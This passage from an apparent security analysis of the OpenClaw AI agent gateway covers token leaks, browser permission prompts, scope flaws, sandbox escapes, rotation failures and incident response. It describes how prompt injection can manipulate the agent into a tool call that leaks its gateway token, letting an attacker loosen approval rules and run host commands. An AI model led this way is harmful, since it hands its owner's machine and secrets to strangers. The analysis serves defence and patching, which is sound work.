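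NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* gives the flaw a score of 8.1 and found no reports of attacks at the time of disclosure. The status of the fix is less certain. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news report, lists version 0.0.35 as the fix for macOS and Linux, and no fix for Windows as of 25 August.

The NemoClaw case is a good argument for requiring a credential even on localhost. Ollama's defences were reasonable for a program that only the local machine could reach. They stopped working when someone else removed that restriction to solve a networking problem, but a token would have continued to work.

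### How far browser prompts help

Browser makers have started to close the gap from their side. Under a standard called Local Network Access, a website needs the user's permission before it can connect to a device on the local network or a program on the same computer. The first versions left out WebSockets, the type of connection that ClawJacked used:

| Browser | Prompt for ordinary web requests | Prompt for WebSockets |
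|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Version 142 | Version 147, 7 April 2026 |
| Firefox | On by default for all users in version 153, 21 July 2026 | Version 154, 18 August 2026 |
| Safari | Not yet, as of July 2026 | Not yet, as of July 2026 |

Google (2025) listed WebSockets as a known gap when opt-in testing began in Chrome 138. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) proposed closing the gap because local WebSockets were open to many of the same attacks. The proposal came on 19 February, a week before Oasis Security published ClawJacked. The Chromium team had already delayed the change several times after talks with people who relied on such connections. *Chrome 147* (2026) confirms that WebSocket connections to local addresses now trigger the prompt. Chrome applies the rule on desktop and Android, but not in WebView, the component that Android apps use to display web pages.

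Mozilla followed in the summer. Its *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) describe the first step, and CyberInsider reports that the released version 154 asks users for permission before letting a public website open a WebSocket to a local program or device. Users can turn this protection off.

Safari is behind in adding the Local Network Access check. In July, Gower (2026) proposed code for it in WebKit, Safari's engine, and noted that "no native permission prompt exists yet" (*Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*).

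These prompts would have made ClawJacked much harder. They should also help against DNS rebinding, since they depend on the address the browser actually connects to. In a Radboud University thesis, *Local Network Access Standard*, van Ieperen (2026) concludes that the prompts effectively mitigate traditional rebinding attacks but offer less protection against some coordinated attackers. An up-to-date Chrome or Firefox should therefore have interrupted the NemoClaw attack, but Itach and Luz do not name the browser in which they demonstrated it.

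A permission prompt keeps a website out only if the user refuses, and legitimate services are teaching people to accept. Okta's *Chrome device permissions* tells users of its sign-in software to select "Allow", because the software runs a small server on the user's computer. Chrome's prompt now asks for permission to "Access other apps and services on this device", which is clearer than the earlier wording about finding devices on the local network but doesn't identify which program the website wants to reach. Someone who allows a site to contact a sign-in tool has no obvious way of knowing that the site could also contact an agent gateway.

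The prompts also apply only when a public website tries to reach a local address, and Chrome does not restrict a link that opens a local page in the main window. The token leak in CVE-2026-25253 used such a link to open the owner's Control UI, which then connected outward to the attacker's server. A browser with the new rules would not show a prompt for either step. It would show one only if the attacker's page then tried to use the stolen token on the gateway through localhost.

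## From a stolen token to control of the machine

An outsider who gains operator control of the gateway (a gateway takeover) can usually run commands without exploiting another flaw, because operators are allowed to run them. This can do as much damage as command injection, even though no program has treated data as a command.

A stolen website session gives a thief much less than a stolen gateway token. A thief who copies the cookie that keeps someone logged in to a webmail site can read and send that person's mail, but can't run programs on the webmail company's servers or the victim's computer, because the site doesn't let its users do either. Many sites also ask for the current password before changing it, so the thief may be unable to lock the owner out. Staff at the company may notice a login from an unusual place and end the session, whereas only the owner watches a gateway on a laptop.

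### Command rights and policy rights

Exec approvals and the sandbox limit what the model can do, but they did not limit someone with a full-access token, because that person could also use the token to change the approval rules and sandbox settings.

The design fault was that one credential granted both command rights and policy rights. Command rights let a client request a command under the current rules, and policy rights let it change those rules, so the rules couldn't restrain anyone who held the credential.

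Separating the two rights only helps if the rules restrict something. Someone who can run any command under the owner's account, outside a sandbox, can probably edit the file that contains the rules. An owner therefore has to limit which commands can run and keep the rules where those commands can't change them. On a default OpenClaw installation, separate rights would achieve little. They matter much more to an owner who has turned on approvals or who shares the gateway with people with limited permissions.

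OpenClaw has separate scopes for these rights, but its code has not always enforced them. In February, GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026) reported that a client with permission to send messages, but not to decide approvals, could use the chat to approve waiting commands. The gateway checked for the right scope when a client called the approval function directly, but the chat feature called the same function through an internal connection with full privileges, which bypassed the client's own limits.

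The list of people allowed to message the agent had the same problem. Only an administrator could change it directly, but a client with write access could change it through the chat, according to OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9*. Version 2026.3.24 fixed this.

OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* describes a third flaw, which affected versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24. Someone with the shared token could present an unapproved device and claim administrator rights for it. The gateway now requires pairing first.

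These mistakes are easy to repeat because every new route to an existing function needs the same check. Trail of Bits, a security company, later audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high severity and none critical. One recurring fault was that permissions got lost in multi-step agent requests, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own post.

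### Three flaws that joined into one path

Suwansathit and colleagues found three flaws, each moderate or high in severity, that together let a tool call written by the model run a command on the host. The maintainers fixed them in separate code changes in February.

Two of the flaws were the unchecked gateway addresses in outgoing messages and in the agent's tools, both of which could leak the token. The third was in the relay that passes commands to node hosts. The relay permitted ordinary commands, such as running a program or showing a notification, but also commands to read and replace the machine's approval rules. An attacker with the token could use the relay to approve a program of their choosing, which would then run with the node host's full privileges.

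Each part of the code relied on an assumption that was easy to defend on its own:

| Part of OpenClaw | Assumption | Why it seemed reasonable | What the fix removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing messages | The address comes from a trusted caller | The callers are parts of the same program | The caller's choice of address on these routes |
| Agent's tools | A tool call will name a safe gateway | Some owners do run a gateway on another machine | Addresses outside the owner's configuration |
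| Relay to node hosts | Anyone who can run commands can also edit the approval rules | Someone who can run commands can already do serious harm | Access to the approval rules through the relay |

The third assumption is circular. On a machine with approvals turned on, an operator could run only the commands that the rules allowed. The relay let the operator remove this restriction on the basis that the operator could already run those commands.

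The attack path was real, but calling it a chain of three flaws overstates how many steps an attacker needed. Either of the first two flaws could send a connection to the wrong server, so they look more like alternatives for the same first step. The researchers give only two advisory numbers for the three flaws, and one of those appears to belong to the Control UI leak, not to the flaw in the agent's tools. The code changes they quote are better evidence than the advisory numbers, and they show three separate repairs.

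Suwansathit and colleagues call the result "unauthenticated" remote code execution. This is correct in that the attacker starts without a credential, but they must first manipulate the model into making the tool call and then reach the gateway with the stolen token. If the gateway listens only on localhost, the attacker needs another way to reach it, such as through the owner's browser.

Relaying commands requires only write access, so the repair to the relay keeps a client with that scope from rewriting the approval rules. A thief with an administrator's token can no longer change the rules through the relay either, but can still edit them through the Control UI.

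The researchers recommend a separate protocol, with stronger proof of trust, for changing approval rules remotely. This addresses the root of the problem, but it would inconvenience people who run a gateway on a machine without a screen and manage it entirely over the network. A milder version would require a second credential before any change that loosens the rules, much as a website may require users to re-enter their password.

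They also propose a single point of enforcement, where each request would carry a record of who started it and the gateway would check that record against the exact command. OpenClaw already has a small version of this. One agent session can send a message to another, and these messages used to reach the receiving model as ordinary user instructions. After a fix, OpenClaw records whether such a message came from an outside user, another session or the program itself.

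A single check of this kind could have stopped the model from connecting to an unfamiliar address, but it would have done less to stop the second half of the attack. Once the token has leaked, the thief opens a new connection unrelated to the earlier tool call, and the gateway would record an operator requesting a command that operators are allowed to run. The researchers argue that the attack path existed because no single point in the program could observe all of it, but part of the path was outside the program.

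### What a shared token still grants

OpenClaw's shared token still gives full operator access over the HTTP interface. According to OpenClaw, the gateway ignores a client's request for fewer scopes there. If an owner gives the token to a script that only needs to read the logs, the gateway won't restrict the script to reading, and if the script leaks the token, whoever obtains it gets the same full access.

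Device identities give narrower access. Each paired device has a record of the role and scopes that someone approved for it, and a device that reconnects and asks for more has to wait for a new approval. The person approving it can't grant scopes they don't have. A device without administrator rights can see and manage only its own pairing entry. OpenClaw also requires an administrator to approve any machine that will run commands.

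These limits apply to a thief who steals the credential of a device with limited rights. They don't help against someone who has the shared token with administrator rights, because that person can approve a new device and give it administrator rights too.

A newer feature lets an owner assign named roles to people. A role can restrict which agents a person uses and whether they can see other people's sessions. The person also gets only the scopes that both the login and the role allow, so a role can't add any. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* explains that the feature is off unless the owner configures it, and recommends a default role that denies everything to anyone without an assigned role.

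Roles suit gateways where people sign in under their own names, for example through a company's login service. A shared token doesn't identify who is using it, so the gateway can't apply that person's limits. Like scopes, roles are meant for people who already trust each other, so they don't replace separate gateways.

For someone running a gateway alone, the practical choice is to use paired devices for everyday connections and keep the shared token in as few places as possible. This makes the token less likely to leak but doesn't limit the damage if it does.

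### Claw Chain

A second set of combined flaws affected the sandbox and the gateway's local interface for tools. The security company Cyera reported four vulnerabilities to OpenClaw on 22 April 2026 and described them publicly in May under the name Claw Chain. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these scores and fixes:

| Flaw | What it allowed | Cyera's CVSS score | What the fix changed |
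|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | Writing files outside the sandbox | 9.6 | OpenClaw verifies the real location and holds on to the file it checked |
| CVE-2026-44113 | Reading files outside the sandbox | 7.7 | The same |
| CVE-2026-44118 | Gaining the owner's rights over the gateway | 7.8 | A token from the server replaces the caller's own claim |
| CVE-2026-44115 | Exposing secrets in environment variables | 8.8 | Stricter analysis of shell text |

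The two file flaws were race conditions. OpenClaw checked that a file was inside the permitted folder, then opened it in a separate step. Between the two steps, an attacker could replace the file with a link to somewhere else, and OpenClaw would open a file it had never checked.

CVE-2026-44118 most closely resembles the theft of a gateway token. Programs that OpenClaw starts on the same machine receive a token for a local MCP interface. OpenClaw checked the token correctly but let the calling program declare whether it was acting for the owner. A program that falsely claimed to do so could access the gateway's configuration and security policy, schedule tasks and manage connected machines. As with the relay, a credential meant for limited work could also give access to security policy.

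The remaining flaw also arose because OpenClaw's command filter and the shell interpreted commands differently. A command could pass the allowlist and still print the values of environment variables, which often include API keys. The flaw mattered only in installations that used an allowlist.

Cyera's research post describes three of the four "Claw Chain" flaws as usable in parallel once an attacker can run code in the sandbox. The fourth is an additional route in allowlist mode. Cyera's shorter summary, *Claw Chain* (2026), instead arranges all four into a sequence from theft to lasting control, as the name implies. The research post is the better guide because blocking one of the three parallel flaws would not have stopped an attacker from using the other two.

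An attacker also needed a foothold, such as a malicious plugin or a successful prompt injection. The file flaws were in OpenShell, a sandbox that OpenClaw can use instead of its usual Docker container, so they did not affect owners who kept Docker. On a gateway without a sandbox, an attacker with the same foothold would not have needed these flaws to reach the host.

The severity of the file flaws is less settled than it appears in the table. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) lists a second score of 6.3 for each, which would make both medium. The lower score makes sense because an attacker has to win a race to exploit them, but writing to the host defeats the purpose of a sandbox, which supports the higher score.

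The maintainers published advisories and merged fixes the day after Cyera's report. According to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*, version 2026.4.22 contains all four fixes.

### What an intruder can reach

After a takeover, the intruder can reach the keys, accounts, files and machines that the owner has connected. OpenClaw's list of what is in the program's data folder shows why some of this access can be hard to undo:

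- **Stored keys.** Some are refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. A thief with a refresh token may keep access after the first access token expires.
- **Chat accounts.** The folder has the login files for WhatsApp and may contain the tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack bots, so an intruder can pose as the owner or as a bot.
- **Files.** Outside a sandbox, commands can read whatever the gateway's account can read. Sandbox workspaces can accumulate copies of files, so deleting the original may not remove the last copy.
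- **Paired devices.** A takeover can spread to other computers that run node hosts, since an administrator can edit their approval rules too.

OpenClaw recommends full-disk encryption and file permissions that keep other accounts on the computer out of this folder. Both are worth having, but neither gives much protection against gateway takeover. The gateway has to read its own files to work, and a command it runs under the same account can read them too. Disk encryption mainly protects a computer that is switched off, such as a stolen laptop.

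Running the gateway under its own operating-system account helps more. An intruder would still get the gateway's keys and chat accounts, but would not automatically get the owner's documents or browser profile.

### Secrets and the sandbox in OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, changed how the gateway collects and stores secrets. It was the project's largest update, with over 16,000 code changes from 933 contributors, according to OpenClaw.

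Setup now begins by scanning the computer for API keys, local models and existing sign-ins to services such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. It then tests the chosen model and saves the working credential. This saves newcomers from having to find and paste a key, but it also makes it easy to give the gateway one without much thought.

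The gateway also has a shared store for secrets, which holds two kinds of entry, according to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*. The Control UI and the command-line tool cannot show a protected secret again after it is saved. Administrators can still see an agent-readable value, and OpenClaw passes it in plain text to commands on the gateway's machine. Those commands can print it or send it elsewhere. When the agent needs a new credential, the owner can type it into a masked prompt, which saves it to the store without adding it to the chat, the transcript or the model's context.

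This makes protected secrets safer. A thief who connects to the gateway can't simply ask for them, and a manipulated model can't repeat a key it has never received. But the protection is in the gateway's interface. The secrets are not encrypted on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a report in The Register. If that is right, an intruder who can run commands as the gateway's user could read the store directly.

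Encrypting the store would help against malware that copies files, as long as the key was stored somewhere else. It would help less against an intruder who controls the running gateway, because the gateway needs to decrypt the secrets to use them.

Owners can also keep using older, less protected storage. OpenClaw's documentation from May, before version 2.0, warned that plaintext credentials still worked and that the agent could read them in files it could access. In September, the project still listed the main configuration file as a sensitive file that may include tokens. Upgrading alone therefore doesn't move every old key into the new store.

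An optional proxy goes further by giving a command a stand-in for the secret and substituting the real value only when a request goes to a website that the owner has named for that secret. A command that prints its environment variables would reveal only the stand-in. The proxy is off by default and works only for commands that run directly on the gateway's machine. Sandboxed commands get neither the secret nor the stand-in, so an owner can't use both the sandbox and the proxy for a command that needs a stored secret.

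The sandbox also remains off by default in 2.0, according to TechSpot and ClawBeat's summary. Turning it on would limit the damage from many mistakes and prompt injections, but an intruder with administrator rights could turn it off again.

Another new feature lets an administrator invite other people into a live agent session, either with full access or limited to reading, suggesting or drafting. This makes the separation of rights more important. Gateways used to have usually one owner and one token, so few people had limited rights to exceed. On a shared gateway, a flaw like the one that let a client with write access approve commands could let a colleague with limited access, or a thief with that colleague's credentials, take control of the machine.

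## What patching fixes and what it leaves open

An owner who installs the latest version after a gateway takeover may still be exposed. An update replaces the program's code but keeps the settings, logins and paired devices, so that owners don't have to set up the gateway again each time. It therefore also keeps any changes an intruder has made to them, and it can't take back anything the intruder has copied.

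People who say that an update fixes a vulnerability could mean any of four things:

- It closes the reported path, so the attack in the advisory stops working.
- It closes the variants, which are other routes to the same harm through a different input or another part of the program.
- It undoes the changes an intruder made while the path was open.
- It invalidates stolen secrets, so the intruder's copies stop working.

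An update nearly always closes the reported attack path. Whether it also closes variants depends on how widely the developers looked for them. The owner usually has to undo any changes an attacker made and replace exposed secrets.

### One owner and one malicious link

Hive Pro's *One Click to Compromise Inside OpenClaw's Critical RCE Flaw* dates the first disclosure of the token leak, CVE-2026-25253, to 26 January 2026, and MITRE published the CVE on 1 February. Imagine an owner who clicked a malicious link on 28 January and installed the fix, version 2026.1.29, on 2 February. That is fairly prompt, but it gave the intruder five days:

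| Date | What happens | What the intruder can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | The Control UI sends its token to the intruder, whose web page uses it to connect to the gateway | The token |
| 28 January, moments later | The intruder pairs a device, loosens the exec approvals and copies an API key | The token, the device, the looser rules and the API key |
| 2 February | The owner installs 2026.1.29 | The token, the device, the looser rules and the API key |
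| 3 February | The owner replaces the gateway token | The device, the looser rules and the API key |
| 4 February | The owner removes the device and restores the approval rules | The API key |
| 5 February | The owner revokes the API key with the model provider | None of these |

The 2 February update protects the owner against future malicious links, because the Control UI now requires confirmation before connecting to a new gateway. It does not remove any access an intruder already has.

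Once the owner closes the malicious page, the intruder needs another way to reach a gateway that listens only on localhost. The token is still useful to the intruder, because websites could still connect to such gateways a month later and the owner might open another of the intruder's pages. An intruder who ran commands outside a sandbox could also have left a program on the machine. In that case, the steps in the table would not be enough, and reinstalling the operating system would be safest.

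The owner would also have been vulnerable to variants. One was the tool call that could send the token to an unfamiliar address, which version 2026.2.14 fixed. Another involved the setup codes that OpenClaw produces for pairing a device. Snyk's *openclaw@2026.2.15 vulnerabilities* reports that anyone who found a code in a chat history, log, screenshot or copied QR code could obtain the gateway's long-lived shared credentials. Because this flaw involved no link or redirected connection, the January patch had no effect on it. Version 2026.3.12 fixed it.

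Variants of the environment-variable flaws lasted longer. Endor Labs' *OpenClaw Has Incomplete Fix for CVE-2026-4039* describes how a configuration file in the agent's workspace could still add harmful variables when OpenClaw started certain command-line programs. The maintainers cleaned those variables in version 2026.3.24. According to GCVE, until version 2026.5.2 a workspace `.env` file could influence which copy of Python ran during Gmail setup. The threat feed CraftedSignal reports that, until 2026.5.27, such a file could also replace the Homebrew program, which installs software on a Mac, while OpenClaw was installing a skill. An owner who installed one of these fixes and then stopped updating would have remained exposed to any flaws fixed later.

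### Replacing a token, and how that can fail

A stolen token leaves few signs, so owners have to act on suspicion. Anyone who used the Control UI on a version before 2026.1.29 and might have opened a malicious link has enough reason to replace the token. This takes a few minutes and some reconnecting of devices, but a stolen token left in place may give a stranger control of the machine. Hive Pro also advises replacing exposed credentials as well as patching. The update should come first, because on the old version another malicious link could leak the new token too.

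Rotation works only if the gateway stops honouring the old secret everywhere. In spring 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers fixed three cases in which it didn't:

| Flaw | What continued to work after rotation | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x | Connections that a device had already opened | 2026.3.31 |
| GHSA-xmxx-7p24-h892 | The old gateway token, until a restart | 2026.4.15 |
| CVE-2026-45005 | The old secret for an incoming webhook, until a restart | 2026.4.23 |

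GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x concerned device tokens, the separate credentials that paired devices use. The gateway checked a device's token when the device connected, and the connection could then stay open indefinitely. Rotating the token did not close existing connections. As VulnCheck explains, an intruder who was already connected could therefore stay connected, although a new connection with the old token would fail.

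The maintainers rated this flaw low and called it "a real but post-compromise revocation gap" in the advisory, which Corgea reproduces. GitLab's *GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x* (2026) scores it 4.2, or medium. A low score is defensible because an attacker needs a stolen credential to exploit the flaw. But owners rotate tokens because they suspect a theft, so the flaw appears just when they are relying on rotation to work.

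GHSA-xmxx-7p24-h892 affected owners who used a SecretRef, a setting that points to a secret stored elsewhere instead of containing it. The gateway looked up the token when it started and kept that value in memory. If the owner changed the stored secret, the running gateway could keep accepting the old token for new requests and connections. According to Corgea, the fix makes the gateway use the current secret for every request and every new WebSocket connection. Corgea also describes a test that rotates the token and confirms that the gateway rejects the old one.

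GitLab's *GHSA-xmxx-7p24-h892* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 8.1, nearly twice that of the open-connection flaw. The gap seems right because an intruder with only an open connection loses access if it drops, while one with a working token can keep coming back until the owner restarts the gateway.

The fix covered the gateway's own token but not webhooks, the web addresses at which a gateway receives messages from other services. GitLab's *OpenClaw's Webhooks SecretRef route secret remains valid after rotation/reload* (2026) describes the same mistake in the webhook code, which kept its own copy of the secret. The old value could remain valid even after the owner ran the command that reloads secrets.

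Restarting the gateway would have dealt with all three flaws, because a restart closes its connections and loads the current secrets. Current versions shouldn't need one in these cases, but it is an easy precaution. OpenClaw still requires a restart for some changes, such as switching from a token to a password or replacing a password supplied through an environment variable.

### Contain, rotate, audit

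OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells an owner who suspects a takeover to contain it, then rotate the secrets, then audit what happened.

To contain the intruder, the owner stops the gateway, along with the macOS app if that app is supervising it. The owner then sets the gateway to listen only on localhost, turns off risky direct messages, makes the agent respond in groups only when mentioned, and removes any rule that admits everyone. These steps have to come before rotating the token because an intruder who can still run commands could read the new one from the configuration file.

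OpenClaw's list of secrets to rotate includes the gateway's token or password, the login secrets on every other machine that can call the gateway, the credentials for WhatsApp, Slack and Discord, and the API keys for model providers. Deleting an API key from OpenClaw does not cancel it, so the owner has to revoke it with the company that issued it.

OpenClaw's instructions do not include a check that the old credentials have stopped working, but the rotation failures are a good reason to add one. After restarting the gateway, the owner can open a private browser window, which has no saved login, and try the old token, which the gateway should refuse. The owner can also confirm on each provider's account page that the old keys are no longer active.

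The audit involves reading the gateway's logs and the agent's transcripts, reviewing recent configuration changes, and rerunning OpenClaw's security audit. The documentation lists the settings most likely to have widened access: the address the gateway listens on, its authentication, the rules for chats, plugins, and the tools that can run with elevated rights. It doesn't list paired devices or exec approvals, but an owner should check both. An intruder with administrator rights could have added a device or loosened the approval rules, and would benefit from those changes long after the token stopped working.

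An intruder who could run commands as the gateway's user could also edit the log, so a clean log doesn't prove that nothing happened. OpenClaw stores logs under `/tmp` by default, and many systems empty that folder when they restart. Anyone investigating an intrusion should copy the logs and transcripts to another machine before rebooting.

Binding Operational Directive 26-04 from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, requires civilian federal agencies to check for signs of compromise before they patch, according to *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog*, thenote.app's summary of a CISA alert. An owner can follow both this rule and the advice to audit last, though they seem to conflict, by stopping the gateway, saving the evidence, installing the update, rotating the secrets and then reading what was saved. Because the gateway stays off throughout, the delay does little harm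 beyond making it unavailable.

### How many gateways had the fixes

In February 2026, SecurityScorecard, a company that scans the internet for insecure systems, judged 63% of the OpenClaw deployments it observed to be vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. It considered 12,812 of the 40,214 deployments it counted, about 32%, open to remote code execution.

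SecurityScorecard also associated 1,493 instances, under 4%, with known vulnerabilities. These figures cannot all measure the same thing, and the article does not define "vulnerable". The 63% may include insecure settings as well as old versions, so it does not show what share of owners had failed to update. The sample also includes only gateways that strangers could find from the public internet, which leaves out most owners who kept the default of listening only on localhost. Those owners may have been better or worse at installing updates.

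Later numbers are harder to use. *ASTELD* (2026), an August paper on classifying AI agents, repeats other sources' reports that attackers could exploit known flaws in more than 15,000 of roughly 500,000 instances on the internet. The earlier and later surveys differ so much in size that they probably counted different things, so the apparent fall in the exploitable share from 32% to 3% may not be real. The absolute numbers of exploitable instances, 12,812 and 15,000, are close. That would fit a group of early installations that nobody ever updated, but it would also fit several other explanations.

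An owner who wanted every security repair mentioned so far would have had to install a new version several times a month through the spring, so delay is understandable. OpenClaw now also maintains a long-term support (LTS) line, and the maintainers put their repairs from a recent audit into both the current version and that line, according to ClawBeat. This should help people who put off updates for fear that new features will break something.

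### Attacks and proofs of concept

Reports about OpenClaw often fail to distinguish a proof of concept, which shows that an attack can work, from evidence that someone has used the attack on a real victim. Infosecurity Magazine writes that exploitation "appears likely" because attack code was public for three high-severity CVEs, which is a reasonable forecast but not evidence of an attack.

In its February assessment of the token leak, CISA noted a proof of concept but not active exploitation. It rated the technical impact as total but judged that the attack was not automatable, presumably because each victim has to open a link or page.

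CISA also maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used. It does not appear to include any OpenClaw flaw. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026), a copy of a vulnerability database entry, marks the open-connection flaw as absent from the catalogue. The catalogue does include flaws in other AI software. In September CISA added one in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different model providers, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). On 23 November it added one in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*.

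OpenClaw's absence is therefore mildly reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for a company's servers, because companies employ people to watch their systems and report break-ins. Someone whose laptop gateway leaks a token through a browser tab may never notice, and is unlikely to send evidence to a government agency if they do.

Honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do, provide more direct evidence. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the security company Pillar Security set up a fake gateway and saw attacks within minutes or hours. The attackers knew OpenClaw's protocol and went straight to the WebSocket interface, ignoring the chat agent and in some cases pretending to be the Control UI. This shows that people were trying to take over gateways on the public internet, but not how often they succeeded against real ones.

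Another decoy was much quieter. *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) reports 42 events on 24 May, all generic probes of the kind that reach almost any web server. For 4 June, it reports 25 events from seven sources and classifies 24 as generic probes and one as a search for an administration page. Nobody tried a password on either day. Two days are a very small sample, and a decoy that imitates the dashboard may attract different visitors from one that imitates the gateway's protocol. Still, the results suggest that not every exposed gateway is under constant expert attack.

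SecurityScorecard found that 549 exposed instances correlated with "prior breach activity", but a machine or network can have a history of breaches unrelated to OpenClaw. VPNCentral's *Hacking Groups Target OpenClaw AI Framework in Mass Attacks* claims over 30,000 compromised setups but gives no method for the count. The number is suspiciously close to the 30,000 instances with serious security risks that *ASTELD* repeats, and a writer could easily have turned "at risk" into "compromised".

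The clearest confirmed theft of a gateway token is still the one Hudson Rock found, in which ordinary malware copied OpenClaw's files from a computer. The malware did not use either of the January flaws, so patching them would not have prevented the theft. Rotating a token after a suspected leak is worthwhile even without proof of mass exploitation, because it takes little effort and a single theft can do a lot of damage.

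### Whether point fixes are enough

A point fix repairs one reported mistake. OpenClaw's maintainers have made hundreds, and whether the long list of advisories reflects badly on the software depends partly on how one reads the dates. Suwansathit and colleagues divide their 470 advisories into three waves of 73, 150 and 247. This looks like steady acceleration, but the waves differ in length. A later study, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), counted 602 published advisories by 15 May, so subtraction gives a rough figure for a fourth period:

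| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Days | Advisories per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 46 | 5.4 |
| 16 April to 15 May | about 132 | 30 | 4.4 |

The daily rate of published advisories peaked in late February and then fell by more than half. By May it was back to about where it had started. Steinberger writes that the number of incoming reports has dropped significantly. The advisories are consistent with that when compared with the peak, but they don't show that the project is running out of flaws. Their dates also depend on when the maintainers published them, which may have been in batches.

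The number of reported flaws may reflect how closely people have examined the code. The security company AISLE found 15 of the first 73 flaws with its own AI system in a couple of weeks, and noted that very few people had been auditing the code despite its many users. AISLE sells this technology and has an interest in reporting high totals, but the example shows how much one team could add to the count. Close examination has also turned up many bugs in other software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that engineers found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects in the first week of Patch the Planet, a programme with OpenAI that uses AI models to examine open-source software.

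The other reading is that the design keeps producing flaws. If each component applies its own trust rules, as Suwansathit and colleagues found, the same mistakes should keep appearing in new places, however many individual flaws the maintainers fix.

That is largely what happened. The maintainers fixed the stale gateway token and then had to fix the stale webhook secret. They restricted variables in one part of the program, but workspace files could still supply them to another. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf* (2026) reported that OpenClaw could fail to apply an existing list of forbidden tools on one route for starting an agent session. More scrutiny explains why people found these flaws so quickly, but not why so many of them come from the same few mistakes.

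The Trail of Bits audit partly supports both readings. According to ClawBeat's summary, the firm used AI-assisted research followed by human review and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. The absence of critical findings is encouraging after hundreds of advisories, some of them critical, and suggests that many of the most serious and easily found vulnerabilities were already gone. The maintainers fixed what the summary calls "all actionable issues" in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS.

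The recurring causes are less encouraging. The auditors found problems where permissions got lost between steps, where OpenClaw had several internal names for the same thing, and where it checked one resource or action and then used another. The file flaws in Claw Chain came from a similar gap between check and use. The auditors also found that a long-running agent process could keep its access after the owner revoked it. This closely resembles the connections that survived token rotation in March. In both cases, the program checked permission at the start and relied on that result for too long.

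The audit also calls for some caution because it ran under Patch the Planet, whose partner, OpenAI, supports OpenClaw with computing and security tools. Steinberger runs a team inside OpenAI. These ties do not make the findings wrong, and publishing 24 of them suggests the auditor was not hiding problems. But the absence of critical flaws would be more convincing if a firm with no connection to the project's backers confirmed it.

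A patch can also be incomplete because the person or program writing it stopped too early. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models, both since superseded, to repair six serious vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known vulnerable route without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Few patches met this standard, and many closed only some of the routes. Trail of Bits replied that the benchmark "misrepresents AI patching" and released data from its own work with people and agents. The dispute matters to OpenClaw because its maintainers use an AI tool to find and fix flaws, but the researchers' standard is also sensible for patches by human programmers.

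Individual vulnerabilities need patches even if a better design would have prevented them, but patching them one by one is not enough when the same mistake can occur in dozens of places. Repairs are more durable when they put a decision in one place, such as the shared check on environment variables, or stop relying on outdated values, such as by looking up the current token for each request. None of these repairs prevents the abuse of intended features. A MITRE investigation of OpenClaw (2026) concluded that the most dangerous attacks may exploit trust, configuration and the agent's autonomy, not low-level bugs alone.

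Removing code also helps, because nobody can exploit a function that isn't there. "Attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works," the security researcher Halvar Flake said in October (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*), after Anthropic's Claude flagged 493 issues in 25 open-source projects in work on reducing how much of their code attackers can reach. OpenClaw has moved some functions out of its core and into optional plugins, which protects owners who leave those plugins out, but installing them all brings back much of the old attack surface.

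## Limiting who can reach the gateway

A gateway's exposure is the set of people and programs that can open a connection to it. Exposure is separate from authentication, which decides whether the gateway accepts a client that has connected, and from authorization, which decides what an accepted client may do. A gateway on a rented server may be reachable from the whole internet, yet a random 256-bit token still keeps out everyone but the owner. A gateway on localhost without a token has a much smaller exposure, but it accepts anything on the machine that connects.

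Even an owner with a strong token has good reason to limit who can connect to the gateway. The login check may have a flaw, a function may lack the check, or the token may already have leaked, and the danger then depends on how many people can connect. Limiting access also helps protect the gateway against flaws that nobody has reported yet, and against known flaws during the days or weeks before the owner installs a patch.

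Blocking incoming connections does little to stop strangers from reaching the gateway through chat. OpenClaw's Telegram adapter usually collects messages over a connection that it opens itself, so a stranger can still write to the bot. Only the list of permitted senders protects that route.

### The address the gateway listens on

A server program binds to the addresses at which it accepts connections. Binding to 127.0.0.1 allows connections only from the same machine, while binding to 0.0.0.0 allows them at every address the machine has.

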